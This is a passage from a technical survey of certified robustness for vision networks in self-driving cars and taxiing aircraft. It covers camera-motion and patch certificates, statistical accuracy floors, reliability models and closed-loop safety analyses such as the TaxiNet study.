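| Pitch (up or down), up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (left or right), up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forwards, up to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertically, up to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The figures in metres and degrees depend partly on the camera's focal length, which the team had to estimate. The rates drop quickly as the range grows. For yaw on MNIST, they fall from 76% at one degree to 25% at five and zero at ten. Not all the zeros for traffic signs are real failures, because 178 of the 600 cases ran out of time. The pixel bounds also include some images that no camera position would produce, so a proof can fail even when no real movement would fool the network. Durand and colleagues note that these sign networks were already known to be vulnerable to pixel-norm attacks.

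They also tested a classifier that shows a pilot whether the runway is visible. It had no robustness training. They certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to one degree.

These proofs assume that the surface is flat, that nothing comes between it and the camera, and that engineers know the lens distortion. Road signs and runways are nearly flat, but pedestrians are not. If the camera rotates without changing position, the formula is exact for any scene, but the program still has to fill in the scenery that the rotation brings into view. On CIFAR-10, with yaw up to 2.5 degrees, the team certified 34% of images when they filled the missing edge with black and 42% with a reflection.

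Another approach to camera motion combines smoothing with a 3D point cloud of the scene. Durand and colleagues point out that engineers then need this point cloud before they can certify anything.

### Cameras combined with lidar

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) certifies detectors that use both. It varies either the angle of the car in front, by up to 30 degrees either way, or its distance, from 10 to 15 metres. The CARLA driving simulator supplies the camera image and the lidar points for each setting.

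The method builds on median smoothing. It divides the rotation range into steps of 0.1 degrees and runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies at each step. It then limits how far the sensor readings can differ, in L2, between any angle and the nearest tested one. Call these limits Mx for the image and Mp for the lidar points, with noise levels σx and σp. For every angle in the range, the detector's median confidence is at least the lowest value, over all tested angles, of the percentile

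q = Φ(−√(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²)).

If the two ratios are 0.4 and 0.3, the square root is 0.5 and q is about 31%. The program therefore takes the 31st percentile of the confidence scores at each tested angle, and the lowest of these is a guaranteed minimum for the whole range.

The next table shows what share of 62 simulated scenes have a certificate. "Detected" means a confidence of at least 0.8, and "well placed" means a 3D box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

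| Detector | Sensors | Rotation to 30°: detected | Rotation to 30°: well placed | 10–15 m: detected | 10–15 m: well placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Combining sensors helped, but no detector did well on everything. FocalsConv was always certified to detect the turned car, but never to place it correctly. An attack search also reduced its correct placements to zero, so the detector itself fails here. MVX-Net, which also combines sensors, had no certificates for placement at rotations up to 25 degrees, even though its boxes stayed well placed in every scene under attack. In its case, the bounds seem to be too loose.

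The guarantees hold with 95% confidence and depend on an assumption that Huang and colleagues checked by experiment but did not prove. The assumption is that within each tiny step, no intermediate angle changes the sensor readings more than the end of the step does. The proofs also concern simulated images of 64 × 87 pixels with one car in front, and real paint, glass and dirt may look different from the simulation.

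### Patches and covered areas

Stickers and mud change a small area by a large amount, so researchers limit the size of the changed area instead of the amount of change. They assume an attacker can place one patch anywhere in the image and give its pixels any values. In *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues surveyed 17 certified defences against such patches for classifiers, object detectors and networks that label every pixel.

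PatchCleanser, the strongest classifier defence in the survey, covers parts of the image with blank masks, placed so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it is.

1. Run the classifier once with each mask. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose label is in the minority and add every other mask to it in turn. If the label never changes, output it.
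3. If no minority label passes, output the majority label.

An image has a certificate if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. If somebody then adds a patch, the classifier still gives the correct label under the mask that hides it, and adding any second mask doesn't change that label. Under a mask that leaves the patch visible, the classifier may give a wrong label, but adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct one, so the wrong label fails the second step. The patch therefore can't force a wrong output, whatever is printed on it.

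This protection reduced accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs by only about one percentage point, while earlier certified defences lost more than ten. It needs about 40 runs of the classifier per image, whereas PatchGuard needs one but loses more than 20 points of accuracy.

The proof covers anything that hides part of the view, such as a leaf or a splash of mud, if it fits inside the assumed patch. It covers several splashes at once only if the masks allow for them. The object must also be recognisable when partly hidden. A 32 × 32 patch takes up about 2% of a 224 × 224 image but would completely cover a distant pedestrian who fills 4 by 8 pixels. No classifier can identify the pedestrian from what remains, so such images cannot get a certificate. Patch defences therefore suit large, close objects that are only slightly covered, and do little for mostly hidden ones, such as a child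 stepping out from behind a parked van.

### Learned image generators

No short formula describes how a runway looks from every position in varying light, so researchers can train a generator, a network that produces images from a few numbers, and attach it to the front of the perception network. The certifier then works with the generator's inputs.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* did this for aircraft taxiing. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two "latent" variables that stand for everything else that varies in the scene. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built on this network, with latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. Another benchmark generates pictures of a vehicle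 ahead from its distance and four latent variables. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the tool must prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator.

With four or five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, a proof can cover a range of positions and appearances rather than only images close to one photograph. But it covers only images that the generator can produce. If the training images were all from cloudy mornings, the generator may never produce the aircraft's own shadow, which caused many of TaxiNet's afternoon errors, and the proof would not cover it. Latent variables also have no fixed meaning, so engineers cannot tell whether a range of −0.8 to 0.8 includes dusk or a wet runway. In the vehicle benchmark, a successful proof shows that two learned networks agree on a distance, but both could be wrong about a real road.

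*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses geometric transformations instead of a learned generator to calculate the image from the vehicle's state. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but geometry alone does not describe weather or lighting.

Smoothing can also use noise that follows natural variation in images. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) compares ordinary pixel noise with noise confined to a manifold, a thin set of natural-looking images. The network's task was to label each pixel of a face photograph as eye, lip, skin and so on. At a noise level of 0.5, 84.27% of pixels had a correct, certified label with manifold noise, compared with 26.87% with pixel noise. The two certificates cover different changes, so the higher figure does not mean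 that the network resists pixel changes better.

### Do these proofs rest on pixel-norm methods?

Supporters of pixel-norm research argue that it provides the tools for every other kind of certificate, and this is true for many of the methods above. Intervals for brightness and blur form a box, as an L∞ ball does, so the same certifiers can process them. Smoothing over parameters uses the same formula as smoothing over pixels, and COMMIT relies on L2 distances between sensor readings.

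Small certified balls can together prove that a network's label is stable under a large change. Brightening a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.05 moves it 19.4 in L2 along a straight line. Balls of radius 127/255 are almost 1 across, so 20 of them in a row cover the line. If the network has a certificate of that radius at each of the 20 centres, its label is the same along the whole line, because neighbouring balls overlap. However, the number of balls needed rises steeply with the number of parameters. Two independent changes of this size would need several hundred, and four would need more than 100,000.

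Other methods rely less on pixel norms. PatchCleanser's proof is based on masks and uses no distance measure, and testing all 223 blurred images only takes time. Certifying homographies required new mathematics for the pixel bounds and changes to the certifier.

A certificate for one kind of image change also cannot replace a certificate for another, even when the same tools can produce both. Durand and colleagues found that the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, some of which had been trained to resist pixel attacks, were less robust to pitch, yaw and forward or vertical movement than to the pixel-norm changes used in an earlier competition. A carmaker that wants to know whether its network copes with a turned camera therefore has to verify it against camera rotation specifically.

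### Causes with no short list of parameters

Fog is a borderline case. A common formula mixes each pixel x with the fog's own brightness A:

x′ = x·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd)),

where d is the distance to the object at that pixel and β is the fog's density. Only β varies, so the fog has one parameter, but the certifier needs the distance at every pixel, and real fog is rarely uniform. A shadow depends on the sun's position and on the shape of whatever casts it. That is manageable for an aircraft's own shadow and much harder for a street lined with trees. For rain on a lens, each drop needs its own position and size.

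Unfamiliar objects have no such description. A program can vary the angle or brightness of a lorry it has a picture of, but nobody can list the parameters whose ranges would produce every object that might lie on a road. A generator does not solve this, because it learns from images already collected. For example, varying the blur or camera angle in an image of an ordinary ramp would not have produced the ramp-closure signs that Waymo's cars drove past.

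Like pixel-norm certificates, most of these can hold for a wrong label. For example, a brightness certificate could prove that a network would still label the overturned lorry "road" at dusk.

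## The argument that certificates bound sensitivity near training data

A certificate covers one image, but a vehicle will meet millions of uncertified images. Mangal and colleagues point out that researchers often leave unclear what certificates for single images imply about a network's overall behaviour. They prove that a network's verified robust accuracy is a lower bound on its accuracy under any changes to the images within the radius.

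Applied to a vehicle, the defence of certificates runs as follows.

1. Engineers run a sound certifier on labelled test images and measure the verified robust accuracy.
2. The correct label of an image stays the same throughout its ball.
3. The test images are a fair sample of what the vehicle will meet.
4. The measured share is therefore a floor for accuracy in operation, even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

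Mangal and colleagues also treat robustness as evidence that a network has learned sensible concepts. They imagine a model that labels a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball. An adversarial example reveals a similar fault, since a meaningless pattern has changed the label. But adding a tennis ball changes an image far more than a small pixel-norm bound allows, so a network that relies on tennis balls could still have a certificate for every picture of a dog.

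### The accuracy floor

Mangal and colleagues' Theorem 5.3 allows an attacker to add a different change to every image, or a random one, as long as no change exceeds ε. For every such attacker,

verified robust accuracy on unaltered images ≤ accuracy on the altered images.

To illustrate the idea of the proof, suppose a network labels 75 of 100 images correctly and has certificates for 60 of those 75. An attacker then alters all 100.

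- On the 60 images, the certificate keeps the network's label the same. The true label has not changed either, so the network is still right.
- On the other 15 images that the network had labelled correctly, the attacker may succeed.
- On the remaining 25, the network was already wrong, and a change could only correct it by luck.

Accuracy under attack is therefore at least 60%. The same argument applies to a detector if "correct" means its output meets a fixed specification, such as a box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

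The theorem assumes that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and that the true label is constant in the ball of radius ε around each image. The proof uses only the second assumption, which implies the first. If two images with different true labels were closer than 2ε, their balls would overlap, and any image in the overlap would need two true labels.

Measured distances between classes support the assumption that classes are separated at the usual radii. It is harder to confirm that the true label stays constant throughout the ball, because this assumption concerns images that no dataset contains. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, about 7% of the test images no longer fitted their labels after an attack at an L∞ radius of 8/255. Engineers can lower the floor to account for such exceptions if they know how common they are. If the true label changes somewhere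 in the ball for at most 7% of images, a floor of 60% drops to 53% at worst. The drop could be much larger for distant pedestrians, because a small change to the image can erase them completely.

The floor also depends on a sound certifier. Tobler and colleagues warn that someone could publish a network that exploits a flaw in a certifier, so that anyone who checks it gets a misleadingly high score. In the demonstration described earlier, the certifier reported 98.42% when the true floor was at most 13.2%. A known error rate lowers the floor far less. If randomized smoothing has a 0.1% chance of giving a wrong certificate for each image, the floor falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

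In theory, the floor could be very high. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Leino showing that, if the classes are far enough apart, there is always a function that labels every image correctly and robustly. For that function, the simple Lipschitz check gives the exact distance to the nearest different label. Approximating it takes a larger network than robustness alone requires, and nobody knows how to train such a network reliably.

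### From a test set to the road

The theorem concerns the true share over all images from some source, but engineers can measure it only on a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent results is likely to stray:

probability that the measured share exceeds the true share by t or more ≤ e^(−2nt²).

With 10,000 images, the right-hand side equals 5% when t = √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.012. If the measured share is 60%, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the true share is at least 58.8%.

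| Independent test images | Margin at 95% confidence | Floor for a measured 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 points | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 56.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 58.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 59.9% |

Video frames are not independent, because most show nearly the same scene as the frame before. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 consecutive frames cover about five and a half minutes of one drive. If the frames come from 100 separate drives, engineers can treat each drive's share as a single result. The average over the drives then has a margin of 12.2 points, however many frames each drive supplies.

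The test images must also come from the conditions of use. A test set from sunny afternoons gives a floor only for sunny afternoons. If 80% of a car's driving matches the test conditions and nobody has tested the rest, the floor for all its driving is 0.8 × 58.8%, or 47%. Adding more sunny-afternoon images cannot raise that floor above 80%.

*ProCerDCL* (2026) gives similar warnings about its own statistical method, which checks whether a compiler has changed a network's behaviour. Its error bounds hold for one fixed distribution, and its random test changes are not a sample of real use. Anyone who chooses a distribution after seeing earlier results needs fresh samples to keep the guarantee. The same caution applies to a test set that engineers have used to pick the best of several networks, because the winner's score may be partly due to luck on those images.

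*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure whether a new environment still matches the old one. The method first estimates how a vision system behaves in one environment and puts an interval around each probability. It then uses data from a new environment to calculate the chance that the system's probabilities there fall inside the same intervals. This gives a two-part guarantee, such as 90% confidence that the old model still applies and, if it does, at least a 99% chance of a safe run. In two simulated tasks, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from shifted ones. An engineer could treat a certified floor the same way, but would need to collect labelled images in every new environment.

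### How little of image space the tested balls cover

The accuracy floor implies that a new image of a familiar kind will often have a certifiable ball of its own, but the image will almost never lie inside a ball that engineers have already certified. Sensor noise alone can put a frame far outside the ball around the previous frame, as in the earlier example of a parked car.

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) notes that researchers verifying vision networks usually place balls around the images in a dataset. The number of balls needed to cover a set of images is its covering number. A ball with an L∞ radius of 0.1 covers a fifth of one pixel's brightness range, so one pixel needs five balls. Two pixels need 5 × 5 = 25, and a 3 × 3 image needs 5⁹, or about two million. A 784-pixel MNIST digit would need about 10⁵⁴⁸.

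Extending an existing certificate outwards by covering a larger ball with certified smaller ones is equally infeasible. In d dimensions, covering a ball of radius R with balls of radius r takes at least (R/r)ᵈ of them. Doubling the certified radius for a 224 × 224 colour image would therefore take more than 10⁴⁵'⁰⁰⁰ smaller balls. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses a related count to bound how many straight-line formulas would describe a network's margin across a single ball. It covers the ball with smaller ones, in each of which one such formula closely matches the margin.

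Nearly all of those 10⁵⁴⁸ balls would contain meaningless static, which no camera on a road will record. But even covering only the thin part of pixel space that real scenes occupy would take an impractical number of balls. A busy street varies in far more than 12 independent ways, such as the height of the sun or the distance to the car ahead, but suppose there were only 12, and that each could move the image by 20 in L2 at right angles to the others. Balls of radius 0.5 are 1 across, so covering this set would take at least 20¹² of them, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. A million cars recording 30 images a second, day and night, would take about four years to collect that many images.

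Noise makes coverage harder because it moves images off the thin set in every direction. Certified balls could contain an image of every possible scene and still miss almost every photograph of those scenes.

A network with a Lipschitz bound has limited sensitivity everywhere, including far from its training data. If its scores can change by at most 1 per unit of L2 distance, that limit holds for photographs taken in fog as well as in sunshine. But two photographs 50 apart can have scores that differ by up to 50, which is enough to allow any label. The limit therefore does not ensure that the scores stay correct over the distances between real images.

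### Dividing the input space into cells

A reliability model tries to fill the gaps between tested images with estimates instead of proofs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate

chance of an error on the next input = sum over all cells of (chance that the input falls in the cell × error rate inside the cell).

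In software engineering, an operational profile gives the probability of encountering each kind of input. Suppose 70% of inputs fall in a cell with an error rate of 0.1%, 20% in a cell with a rate of 1%, and 10% in a cell with a rate of 20%. The overall error rate is 0.07% + 0.2% + 2% = 2.27%, and the least common cell contributes most of it.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes.

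1. They measure the smallest distance between points of different classes, about 0.004, and cut the square into 250 × 250 cells of that width. Each cell should then have a single true label.
2. From the density of the data, they estimate how often a new point will fall in each cell.
3. They run the classifier on random points in each cell and count the errors.
4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its weight and add up the results.

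Cutting up pixel space in this way would produce too many cells to evaluate, so for photographs they first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and can approximately rebuild the image from them. They divide the compressed space into cells, evaluate only the cells that inputs are most likely to fall in, and test the classifier in pixel-norm balls around images from those cells.

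| Data | Cells evaluated | Ordinary test error | Average error over cells, unweighted | Estimated error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 62,500 | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

For CIFAR-10, including altered images almost triples the estimated error rate. At 6.7 seconds per cell, the calculation takes about 43 hours on one machine. Weighting matters most for MNIST, where the classifier does much better in the common cells than in the rare ones.

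The method's weak point is how it labels cells that contain no data. Zhao and colleagues run the classifier on random inputs from such a cell and treat its most common prediction as the true label. They justify this by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. But if the classifier gives the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, the method treats that label as correct and calculates an error rate of zero. For example, a network that consistently labelled an overturned lorry "road" would lower the estimated error. This may help to explain why the estimate for the points in a square is lower than the ordinary test error.

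Zhao and colleagues suggest that formal proofs could replace sampling inside a cell. A proved ball is usually smaller than the cell, so a cautious engineer would count only the share of the cell that the ball fills and treat the rest as errors. In high dimensions, that share is tiny. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses MNIST cells with an L∞ radius of 0.3. A certified ball of radius 0.1 at the centre of one of these cells fills (1/3)⁷⁸⁴ of its volume, or about 10⁻³⁷⁴, so the cautious error rate would be practically 100%. Certificates contribute to these models only if they cover whole cells or if real inputs cluster near the centre, but the models assume that inputs are spread evenly within each cell.

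A newer method measures how much of a region is safe. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) split a region into pieces and use linear relaxation to find parts of each piece where every input provably meets a specification. They then use random samples to estimate what share of the region those parts fill, and they can give some inputs more weight than others. The method can handle a patch of arbitrary pixels on an otherwise fixed image, where far fewer values vary than in the whole image. It could give such a region a useful score even when a few patterns on the patch fool the network, whereas an ordinary certificate would fail.

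Dong and colleagues extended the cell model to robots. They sample balls at random instead of choosing the most common cells, then weight the results and calculate a confidence limit. They tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Training on adversarial examples lowered the estimated error rate for the underwater vehicle, as it did for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the wheeled robot, the same training cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. According to the model, such a large loss could make the robot less reliable overall, which a comparison of certified radii alone would not have shown.

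The extended model rests on seven assumptions, and Dong and colleagues discuss which ones may fail. One is that the data match the operational profile, but engineers often collect similar numbers of images for every class, so a rare sign may be as common in the data as an empty road. Another is that the cells' error rates are independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. In 2021, they doubted that any equally rigorous model could rely on weaker assumptions.

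### Shifts bounded on average

Another extension, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022), keeps the proof but bounds the average change across a collection of images, so some images may change a great deal if others change little. It measures the shift between two collections by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that turns one collection into the other.

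Their classifier adds random noise to each image once and labels the result. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the average L2 change is at most ε, accuracy can fall by at most

erf(ε / (2√2·σ)) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1.

With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, accuracy can fall by at most 19.7 percentage points, so a classifier with 80% accuracy keeps at least 60.3%. The guarantee is the same whether every image changes by 0.25 or a tenth of them change by 2.5 and the rest don't change. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 would not cover the images that change by 2.5.

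The proof compares the clouds of noisy copies around an original image and its altered version. Where the clouds overlap, the classifier receives the same inputs in both cases, so only the part that does not overlap can change its accuracy. That part grows more slowly as the alteration gets larger. Concentrating a fixed total of change on a few images therefore cannot lower average accuracy by more than the formula's bound for the average change.

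Certificates can cover much larger shifts when they measure the change in colour or brightness instead of pixel distance. On CIFAR-10, one version of Kumar and colleagues' method guarantees 87.1% accuracy under colour shifts of any size, which strengthen or weaken red, green and blue separately. This version gives the classifier a single colour channel, chosen at random and rescaled so that its brightest value is 1. The rescaling cancels the effect of the shift on that channel. Computing such guarantees from 100,000 samples takes about 25 seconds and gives 99.9% confidence.

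This guarantee concerns overall accuracy and does not show that any particular prediction is stable. It also assumes that the shift changes the images but not their labels. If a second city has more pedestrians than the first, the mix of labels differs, so the distance between the two collections is infinite by definition and the guarantee gives no useful bound. An engineer also has to know ε, which requires measuring how far the new images have shifted, using a distance that the theorem covers. Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work. With ordinary pixel distance, even a uniform brightness change of 0.05 moves a 224 × 224 image by 19.4, and for σ = 0.5 the guarantee then allows accuracy to fall by practically 100 points.

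### What a proof adds to testing

A certificate rules out any error-causing change within the ball, which no amount of testing can do. If 3,000 random changes to an image cause no error, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such changes would. Changes that cause errors may still exist, and an attacker needs only one. Testing with known attacks is a better way to look for them, but as Mangal and colleagues note, the resulting accuracy holds only for the attacks tried.

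In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, for example, the network without certificates withstood known attacks on about four percentage points more of the test images than the certifiable one, but a better attack might lower its score by any amount. No attack within the radius can lower the certifiable network's accuracy on those images below the verified 65%, so someone who expects skilled attackers could reasonably prefer it.

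Mangal and colleagues conclude that certification is useful mainly when it shapes training. They cite a 2021 competition in which tools needed up to five minutes per image to settle 80% of cases on a small network trained only against attacks. Networks trained for certification achieved much higher verified scores and could be checked faster.

Dong and colleagues question whether worst cases are the right target. They argue that every practical application accepts some risk, so engineers need to know what proportion of nearby inputs cause errors, and that hardly any network will resist every change to every input. This is persuasive for sensor noise, which isn't chosen to make the network fail. A network that fails on one in a billion noisy copies of an image would lose its certificate even though the failure might never occur on the road. If an attacker can set the pixel values, the proportion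 is almost irrelevant. The value of the proof depends on how often vehicles will face such attackers, which is still unknown.

### A new ball for every frame

A fast certifier can run on each frame as the camera takes it, which puts a new ball around every live image. The images then no longer need to lie near tested ones, so the covering numbers no longer matter. Because the calculation does not use the training data, the certificate is equally valid in fog, in a new city or at night, but it still does not establish that the label is correct.

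How often a frame will pass remains uncertain. A floor of 58.8% means that at least that share of frames from the tested conditions will have a correct label and a certificate. Up to 41.2% may have a wrong label or no label, and the vehicle needs some way to continue without those frames.

An attacker can also make more frames fail the check. Under the Lipschitz method, changing an image by 36/255 in L2 can shrink its certified radius by up to the same amount, so an image needs a starting radius of 72/255 to be sure of keeping 36/255. The best CIFAR-10 network in the earlier comparison labels 81.7% of test images correctly with a radius of at least 36/255, and 55.8% with at least 108/255. Under such an attack, the share of images guaranteed to be labeled correctly and still pass the check could be well below 81.7%, though not below 55.8%.

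Engineers can monitor the pass rate without knowing any correct labels. If 65% of frames passed in testing and only 40% pass in a new town, the images or the network's response to them has changed. A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because unfamiliar objects can receive certificates too.

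## From a stable network to a safe car or aircraft

Even if every camera frame had a certificate, engineers could not predict the vehicle's path from the certificates alone. The network's estimate determines a steering command, which changes the vehicle's position and therefore the next image, forming a closed loop. To prove that an aircraft stays on the taxiway, engineers need a bound on the network's errors, the controller's steering rule, and models of how the aircraft's position determines the image and how the aircraft responds to steering.

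### Multiplying worst cases around the loop

A limit on the network's sensitivity to pixel changes can be one factor in a product in such a proof. Suppose an aircraft starts where engineers have taken a photograph, and the network's estimate there is wrong by at most 0.1 metres. The aircraft then moves a distance d.

1. The movement changes the image by at most 100 × d in L2. At that rate, a move of 10 centimetres changes the image by up to 10.
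2. The network turns each unit of image change into at most K metres of change in its estimate. The estimate therefore moves by at most 100K × d.
3. The true position moves by at most d, so the error is now at most 0.1 + (100K + 1) × d.
4. The controller keeps the aircraft safe if the error never exceeds 0.5 metres.

The proof holds if d is at most 0.4/(100K + 1). For a useful network, K must be at least 0.01, because the estimate has to move by a metre when the aircraft moves sideways by a metre. The table shows how many photographs would cover a taxiway 1 kilometre long and 16 metres wide, if d is the larger of the forward and sideways distances.

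| K (metres per unit of L2) | Largest move covered | Photographs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 cm | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 cm | 3 million |
| 0.5 | 0.8 cm | 65 million |

These counts cover only one heading, time of day and kind of weather. For an ordinary network, K could be much larger still, because multiplying together each layer's limit usually overstates the network's sensitivity.

The product is also too pessimistic because its two worst cases may never occur together. The proof has to use K = 0.5 even if the network responds to real movement at a rate close to 0.01 and reaches 0.5 only for a speckled pattern that no movement of the aircraft produces.

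A single certificate covers a similarly short distance. Suppose it proves that the estimate shifts by at most 0.3 metres within an L2 radius of 0.5. If the image changes by 100 L2 units for each metre the aircraft moves, the certificate covers a move of 5 millimetres. Ordinary camera noise could push the image outside that radius even before the aircraft moved.

### Bounding the estimation error near training data

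Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, avoid this product by treating the camera and network as one function. They ask how quickly the error in the estimate grows as the vehicle moves away from a position in the training data. If the error at the training positions is at most R₀, and grows by at most S metres per metre of movement, then

error ≤ R₀ + S × distance from the training data.

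The controller determines how errors affect the vehicle's path. Let d₀ be the vehicle's greatest distance from the training data if its position estimates were perfect, and let c be the greatest deviation that a one-metre error can cause. Then

distance from the training data ≤ d₀ + c × error.

Each inequality depends on the other. A larger error takes the vehicle farther from familiar positions, where the error may grow again. Combining them gives

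distance ≤ (d₀ + c × R₀) / (1 − c × S),

as long as c × S is less than 1 and the resulting distance stays within the region where S is valid. With R₀ = 0.1, S = 0.2, d₀ = 0.3 and c = 2, the vehicle stays within 0.83 metres of the training data and the error never exceeds 0.27 metres. If S is 0.5, c × S equals 1 and the bound disappears.

In the earlier example with K = 0.5, multiplying the worst cases would give S = 51. The controller would then have to keep c below 0.02, so that a one-metre error moved the aircraft less than 2 centimetres. It could do that only by almost ignoring the camera. Dean and colleagues also show that for some systems the condition on c × S is necessary, because an error function with slope S can make the vehicle unstable once the product reaches 1.

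To estimate S, they sample many positions around each training point, take the steepest growth in error they find, and add a margin for positions between the samples. The margin depends on an assumption about how smoothly the error varies. The number of samples rises quickly with the number of dimensions. A grid with 20 steps per dimension needs 400 samples for two dimensions and 160,000 for four.

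The method was tested on simple images of a moving white circle and on 800 × 600 images from a dashboard camera in the CARLA driving simulator. One of the perception systems for CARLA was a small network trained on about 30,000 images. In 200 runs for each set-up, controllers designed with the condition stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away from it until perception failed.

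This guarantee doesn't use a pixel norm, but it assumes that the vehicle's state alone determines the image, so S does not cover a new shadow or a change made by an attacker. A pixel-norm certificate could cover some of these changes. If certificates prove that a small attack on any frame shifts the estimate by at most 0.05 metres, engineers can add 0.05 to R₀. In the example, the greatest distance from the training data then rises from 0.83 metres to 1 metre.

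Later research extends the approach to other kinds of controller. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) designs controllers that remain safe despite errors in the measurement model. *Seeing is Believing* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues) covers vehicles with nonlinear dynamics and lets the error bound vary with the vehicle's state.

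### The taxiing study

Engineers can also use measured error rates instead of worst cases, which gives a probability of failure rather than a proof that failure is impossible. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, using 11,108 images that Boeing supplied. They counted it as a failure if the aircraft left the taxiway, meaning it was more than 8 metres from the centre line, or if it pointed more than 35 degrees away from the line's direction.

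1. They divided the aircraft's position across the taxiway into five bands and its heading into three.
2. They ran the network on all the images and counted how often each true band led to each estimate.
3. They replaced the camera and the network with a random draw that has the same error rates.
4. They connected this draw to a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one. A program called PRISM then calculated the chance of failure within a given number of steps.

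The size of the network makes no difference to the calculation, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. The measured rates for heading were:

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The researchers then added a run-time guard, which checks each image and rejects the network's estimate if the image fails. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed.

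| | All images | Images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct heading | 69.99% | 76.00% |
| Correct position | 62.39% | 65.78% |

The guard used rules, not a robustness certificate. The team had mined these rules from the network, and they linked certain patterns of internal values to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The researchers write that a local robustness check could serve as a guard in general. They could not use an existing one here because TaxiNet outputs measurements instead of labels, contains a type of unit that the available tools did not handle, and came without its training data.

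The network gave the wrong heading for 3,333 images, and the guard rejected 1,143 of them, about a third. It also rejected 840 images that the network got right.

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that both kinds of failure were less likely with the guard. Their published rates show this over the first three steps. Without the guard, an aircraft on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, turns right by mistake 26.6% of the time, mostly because the network reports that it is pointing left. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right. In 19.9% of such cases the controller goes straight on instead of turning back, which takes the aircraft to the edge. In 17.2% of those cases the aircraft goes straight on again and leaves the taxiway. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.91%. With the guard, the rates are 23.7%, 14.9% and 11.1%, and the product is 0.39%, not counting runs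 that abort.

These figures depend on the assumption that there is no distribution shift. The images must be independent samples of the conditions the aircraft will meet, and those conditions must not change. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe relaxing this assumption as challenging but important.

The model also draws a new error at every step, but a shadow that misleads the network in one frame will probably still be there in the next. The same applies to the guard. If 17.9% of images failed independently, three in a row would fail only 0.6% of the time, but glare could make all three fail together.

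The measured rates are uncertain, so the team also calculated confidence intervals for the risk of failure. The intervals were narrower with the guard, but the calculation was much slower and could not go beyond a time horizon of four within the two-hour limit.

### Errors that do not lead to failures

In the taxiing model, the network gets both position and heading right in only 57% of cases when the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight. Yet the aircraft leaves the taxiway within three steps in about 1% of runs, partly because a single wrong turn is not enough to take it off. Errors in position and heading can also cancel out. If the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is right of the line and pointing left, the controller still correctly keeps the aircraft straight.

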